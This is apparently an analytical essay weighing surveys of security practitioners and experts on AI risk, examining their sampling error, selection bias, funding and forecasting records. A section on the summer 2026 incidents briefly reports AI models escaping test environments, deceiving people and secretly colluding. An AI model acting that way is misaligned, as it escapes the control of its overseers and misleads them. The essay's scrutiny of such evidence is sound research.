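People who care about a danger are more likely to work on it and to answer surveys about it. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, but only 9 percent of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement. This movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and gives unusual attention to risks from AI. Some of the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters may therefore reflect differences between members of the movement and everyone else.

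Attrition could also have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The commenter suggested that a months-long debate about the end of the world attracts experts who are unusually open to strange ideas, and that such people are more easily persuaded that AI could cause it. This is a guess, because nobody tested the participants' personalities.

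Self-selection makes it harder to explain why IST's practitioners gave lower probabilities than the tournament's AI specialists. Most of the practitioners also worked on AI, and an organisation worried about AI had paid for their survey, so selection probably raised their figures too. The simplest explanation is that selection raised the AI specialists' figures more.

### The years between the surveys

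The main survey of machine learning researchers took place in October 2023, and IST's in mid-2026. In between, AI went from writing passable essays to finding and exploiting software flaws by itself. A difference between the two surveys may therefore reflect a change in opinion over time rather than a difference between the professions.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about AI's impact in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, as IST's survey was opening. Both the experts and the superforecasters expected a larger impact the second time. Since their expectations rose that much within nine months, opinion could shift a great deal over almost three years.

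This probably best explains why the two groups differ on when they expect human-level AI. The researchers put the chance at 50 percent by 2047, while the practitioners' median best guess was 2032. However, the researchers' question also required machines to be cheaper than human workers.

The timing of the surveys explains less of the difference over extinction. The median in AI Impacts' surveys was the same in 2023 as in 2016, although AI had improved greatly. If time alone had made everyone more worried, IST's practitioners would have given higher probabilities for the worst outcomes than the earlier groups did, but they didn't.

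To separate the effect of profession from the effect of survey date, someone would have to ask both groups the same question in the same month. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes close. It includes computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy experts, and a summary posted with *Introducing LEAP* reports only small differences between them. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth wave, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public all estimated the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population. Security practitioners were not a separate group. Bridget Williams, who works at the institute and co-wrote IST's report, said at the launch event that these practitioners had been "very difficult to reach in the past", according to Mauro. Now that IST has reached 111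 of them, the institute could ask the same people its question about deaths caused by AI.

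## How much weight can these surveys bear?

The surveys are fairly good evidence of what national security practitioners who work on AI believe about it. They are weaker evidence of what whole professions believe, and even weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

A survey can accurately report what a profession believes even when most of the profession is wrong. In late February 2014, *TRIP Snap Poll I* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) asked IR scholars whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine. The poll went to all 2,805 scholars the researchers had identified in the United States, and the 908 who replied closely resembled the profession in gender, rank and type of university. Fourteen percent said yes and 57 percent said no. The poll closed on February 27, and Russian forces controlled Sevastopol airport the next day, according to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's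 military intervention?*

### Sampling error and selection bias

Even a random sample differs somewhat from the population by chance. The usual margin of error, which should cover the true figure in about 95 of 100 random samples, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Here p is the share of respondents who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is 50 percent:

| Respondents | Number | Widest margin of error |
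|---|---|---|
| IST's biological and chemical weapons section | 25 | ±20 points |
| IST's cyber section, and its nuclear section | 42 each | ±15 points |
| IST's whole sample | 111 | ±9 points |
| TRIP's 2014 poll | 908 | ±3 points |

Of the 25 weapons specialists, 52 percent said AI favours offence. If they were a random sample, the share of all such specialists who hold this view could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters. Some results are more reliable. For example, 50 percent of the 42 nuclear respondents were concerned about AI in nuclear command systems and 21 percent were positive, a difference slightly larger than chance would easily produce.

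Selection bias arises when the people who answer differ systematically from those who don't. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that recruiting through IST's networks probably brought in too many people who consider AI important. This bias could be larger than the sampling error. Suppose one in five national security practitioners works on AI, and 70 percent of them think it makes war more likely, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The true figure would be 46 percent, but in a sample like IST's, where 85 percent work on AI, the result would be about 66 percent.

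That error of 20 points is twice the margin of sampling error for 111 people, and a larger sample from the same networks wouldn't reduce it. In the report's foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that IST chose the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction, but a larger sample only reduces errors due to chance.

We also don't know how the 239 of IST's 350 invitees who did not complete the survey would have answered. About 60 of the 111 respondents said AI will increase the risk of US–China escalation. The share of all invitees who hold that view would be 17 percent if none of the missing 239 agreed and 85 percent if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't determine from the completed questionnaires where in that range the true share falls.

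IST gave every respondent the answer options in the same order, which may also have biased the results. The 16 interviews are a smaller concern. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that people may give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer, but if four of the 16 had done so on a question, the result would have changed by less than four points.

Surveys that try to reach a whole profession also get no reply from most of its members. TRIP's response rate fell from 32 percent in 2014 to under 16 percent in 2026, and Milner and colleagues got replies from 11.6 percent of the 17,437 scholars they contacted in 2020. TRIP's checks on gender and rank reveal little about how worried its respondents are about AI. Its best protection against self-selection is that its polls cover current affairs in general, so few scholars would take part just to answer one added question about AI.

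### Age in the CFR survey

CFR polled its own members and partner institutes. Brandt and Segal say this let them capture experts' expectations rather than the broader population's. How much weight the survey can bear depends more on whether CFR's members resemble other foreign policy experts. Brandt and Segal do not say how many people CFR emailed, so we can't calculate a response rate.

The members who answered were mostly North American (84 percent) and often 65 or older. Their ages affected the main result, on who will be able to build frontier AI. The 29-point difference between those aged 35 to 49 and the oldest group is about twice its margin of error, so it's unlikely to be due to chance.

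A younger sample could have reversed the published result, in which 46 percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected diffusion:

| Age group | Expected concentration | Share of the sample | Share in an invented younger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 61% | 28% | 50% |
| 50–64 | 53% | 28% | 35% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 41% | 15% |
| **Overall share expecting concentration** | | **46%** | **54%** |

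The age mix matters even more for predicting policy. In 2035, the youngest of these groups will be in their mid-forties to late fifties, when many people hold senior posts, while everyone in the oldest group will be at least 73. Only about 1 percent of respondents were under 35.

Age may not be the cause of the difference, since the younger members might, for example, be more likely to work in AI companies. IST reports its respondents' length of government service but not their ages, so we can't tell whether its results depend on age in the same way.

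### A funder with a stake in the results

The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, is a campaigning organisation and benefits if the results make security officials seem worried. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said in the Institute for Security and Technology's press release that the work should serve as a "wake up call for policymakers".

Under IST's independence policy, supporters don't determine a report's conclusions. Outside experts tested the questions before the survey launched, and the report explains how the team cleaned the data and how many respondents each check flagged. IST's offer to let other researchers analyse the data may be the most useful safeguard, because a sceptic could recalculate the results. However, the data can't show what people outside IST's networks think.

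Some of the published results would disappoint campaigners against advanced AI, which is good evidence that the funder did not dictate the findings. Most respondents put the probability of extinction below 1 percent, and almost as many favoured speed as favoured safety. The report also quotes people who reject the idea of AGI.

A funder could still influence which subjects a survey covers and which results get attention. IST's press release opens with the finding that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit, but that finding covers only half the sample. IST's mistakes in describing its results, such as overstating support for mandatory cybersecurity rules, also tend to make respondents look more alarmed or keener on regulation than they were. But organisations often exaggerate their findings to attract attention, whoever pays for the research.

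### The incidents of summer 2026

IST's survey closed just days before a series of disclosures about AI models that had left their test boundaries. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite these:

| Date of disclosure | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | A security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face during a model evaluation |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations |
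| August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | A security incident |
| August 6 | WIRED | A model from the Chinese company Moonshot that escaped its test environment |

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the incidents showed AI could carry out an entire hack by itself, deceive people and secretly collude. In August, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to control it.

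Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the incidents would surely have influenced the results. They would probably have raised the 33 percent median for AI operating outside human control. Their effect on other answers is harder to predict. Someone who learned that a model had escaped might become more worried, but might also be reassured if engineers quickly stopped it. Since respondents could rank only three threats, the share choosing misuse could fall because more people chose threats related to control, even if no one became less worried about misuse.

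The survey can serve as a baseline, as Tkeshelashvili suggests, if IST asks the same people the same questions again. With new respondents, it would be hard to tell whether different answers were due to the incidents or to the change in sample.

Opinion may also have changed during the survey. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and IST could compare answers from before and after that date. But if half the respondents answered before the launch and half after, the two groups' results would have to differ by about 19 points before we could rule out chance.

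### How well political experts forecast

To use the surveys as evidence about AI itself, we need some reason to trust the respondents' forecasts. The best-known test of political forecasting is a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which he and Dan Gardner summarise in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than if they had followed a simple rule of predicting more of the same.

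Thinking style mattered more for accuracy than qualifications or access to secret information. Experts who drew on many sources and often qualified their arguments with words like "however" were slightly more accurate, and less confident, than those who applied one big idea to everything.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that people often exaggerate these results. The earlier study did not show that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and it had no data on whether forecasting more than five years ahead is futile. The team therefore analysed a smaller set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead.

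They scored accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. A false alarm here is an event that a forecaster considered more likely than not but that didn't happen:

| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Specialists' false alarms | Others' false alarms |
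|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries acquiring nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 23% | 45% |
| Borders changing | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 27% |

Specialists on nuclear proliferation overestimated the risk less than others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study because doing so makes their work seem more important. This is weak evidence that working on AI risks doesn't automatically make people alarmist about them, since only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country.

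Loss of control is also harder to forecast than nuclear proliferation, where experts could look at reactors and known weapons programmes. Nuclear war may be a better comparison, because none had happened since 1945. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 11 percent that a nuclear war would occur within 25 years, against 18 percent for the others. The specialists scored better because no nuclear war occurred, but they would have scored worse if one had. A good forecasting record before a rare catastrophe is therefore little evidence that low estimates of its probability were right.

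Experts have also made large errors about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists in its 2022 tournament gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI achieved this in July 2025. Underestimating AI's abilities doesn't imply underestimating its danger, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

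In the same tournament, though, the group's median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical participant's, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The median of IST's 111 answers may likewise be more accurate than most of the individual answers. But taking a median doesn't remove errors that most respondents share, such as a misunderstanding of how AI models work.

### Overconfidence among security officials

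The closest evidence on the kind of people IST surveyed comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025). Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials in advanced military education programmes. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and made 63,130 judgements about whether statements on world affairs were true. In most groups, more than 90 percent of people took part, so selection bias is much less of a problem than in IST's survey.

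The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything.

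Two minutes of reading about this bias improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a large gain for so little effort, but the improved score is still worse than the score for always answering 50 percent.

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they read. He asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. Across 280 such questions, the average probabilities for the two versions added to 110 percent instead of 100. IST could test for the same bias by asking half its respondents how likely AI is to stay under human control.

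If IST's practitioners are similarly overconfident, the lowest quarter of their estimates for loss of control (15 percent or less) and the highest quarter (75 percent or more) are probably both too extreme. We can't infer from this whether the 33 percent median is too high or too low.

We also can't apply Friedman's results to extinction. He advises officials who think something is unlikely to consider putting its probability closer to 40 percent than to 10. That may be sensible for statements like those in his survey, many of which were true, but it would be absurd for an event as rare as human extinction.

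Friedman measured quick intuitions rather than formal assessments, and studies of real intelligence work have had mixed results. He cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. IST's respondents spent 30 to 50 minutes on more than 70 questions, so their answers are probably closer to the quick judgements Friedman studied than to formal assessments.

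### Crises that experts predicted or missed

IR scholars did better on Ukraine the second time. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* reports a poll that opened in December 2021, in which 56 percent said Russia would use force there within a year and 20 percent said it would not. The question also covered much smaller operations than the full-scale invasion that followed in February 2022.

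In 2014, scholars of security or Russia were only a little more likely than others to foresee Russia's intervention in Ukraine, and scholars at the top 25 institutions were the least likely, according to Erik Voeten's analysis for Good Authority. He warns that many of these subgroups are small.

CFR's Preventive Priorities Survey has a mixed record. Paul Stares, who runs the survey, said in the podcast episode *2023: What's the Worst That Could Happen?* that about eight of the ten top-tier contingencies for 2022 had happened. The experts had given the war in Ukraine an even chance. Stares's count was informal, and many items on CFR's lists describe existing conflicts getting worse, which is easier to predict than a new war.

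HuffPost (2014) checked the survey's forecasts for 2014 and found more misses. It credited the survey with anticipating worse violence in Syria, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan, but the conflict in Ukraine and the war in Gaza weren't on the list, and unrest in Venezuela was ranked low. Stares's count would not include such omissions, because it covers only dangers that CFR listed. Surveys about AI could have the same problem, since the most serious danger may be one that nobody has thought to include in a questionnaire.

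CFR could test its ratings more rigorously by checking how often events rated at each level of likelihood happen. For example, if experts correctly give a major cyberattack an even chance every year, the probability that none happens in five years is about 3 percent.

### Why mistaken beliefs still matter

Robert Jervis argued that leaders act on their perceptions, accurate or not, which is a reason to survey officials even if they forecast badly. For example, if a rival is building up its armed forces, officials who see this as aggression may respond harshly, while those who see it as a sign of insecurity may hold back. American officials who believe China is about to gain a decisive lead in AI may rush untested systems into service, whether or not they are right.

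Friedman gives the example of senior members of the George W. Bush administration, who made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that US forces could easily stabilise the country. In a 2002 survey, their answers would have been good evidence about what the United States would do, even though they would have been poor evidence about Iraq.

This argument supports surveying officials more than it supports surveying scholars. Maliniak and colleagues write that IR scholars overwhelmingly thought the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a bad idea, but that their consensus played no part in the debate over whether to invade. In a 2008 survey, IR scholars rated their discipline as less influential than economics, medicine and law.

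Even officials' beliefs are an imperfect guide to policy. IST's respondents include former officials, who can advise the government but no longer give orders. Current officials work in large organisations, and Friedman notes that group discussion sometimes reduces individual biases and sometimes makes them worse. In their foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report, Shanahan and Reiner complain that institutions have failed to act on what practitioners believe. If so, those beliefs may be weak evidence of what the government will do.

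Shanahan and Reiner also write that practitioners have "largely gotten right" their verdict on AI. Jervis's argument doesn't support this claim, because it explains why beliefs matter without showing that they are true.

His argument also applies to both sides in a conflict, but IST surveyed only people based in the United States. Whether a crisis over Taiwan becomes a war may depend as much on what Chinese officials believe about AI as on what Americans believe. The Atlantic Council's latest survey included just one Chinese citizen. Learning what Chinese officials think would probably help more in predicting such a crisis than surveying another hundred Americans.
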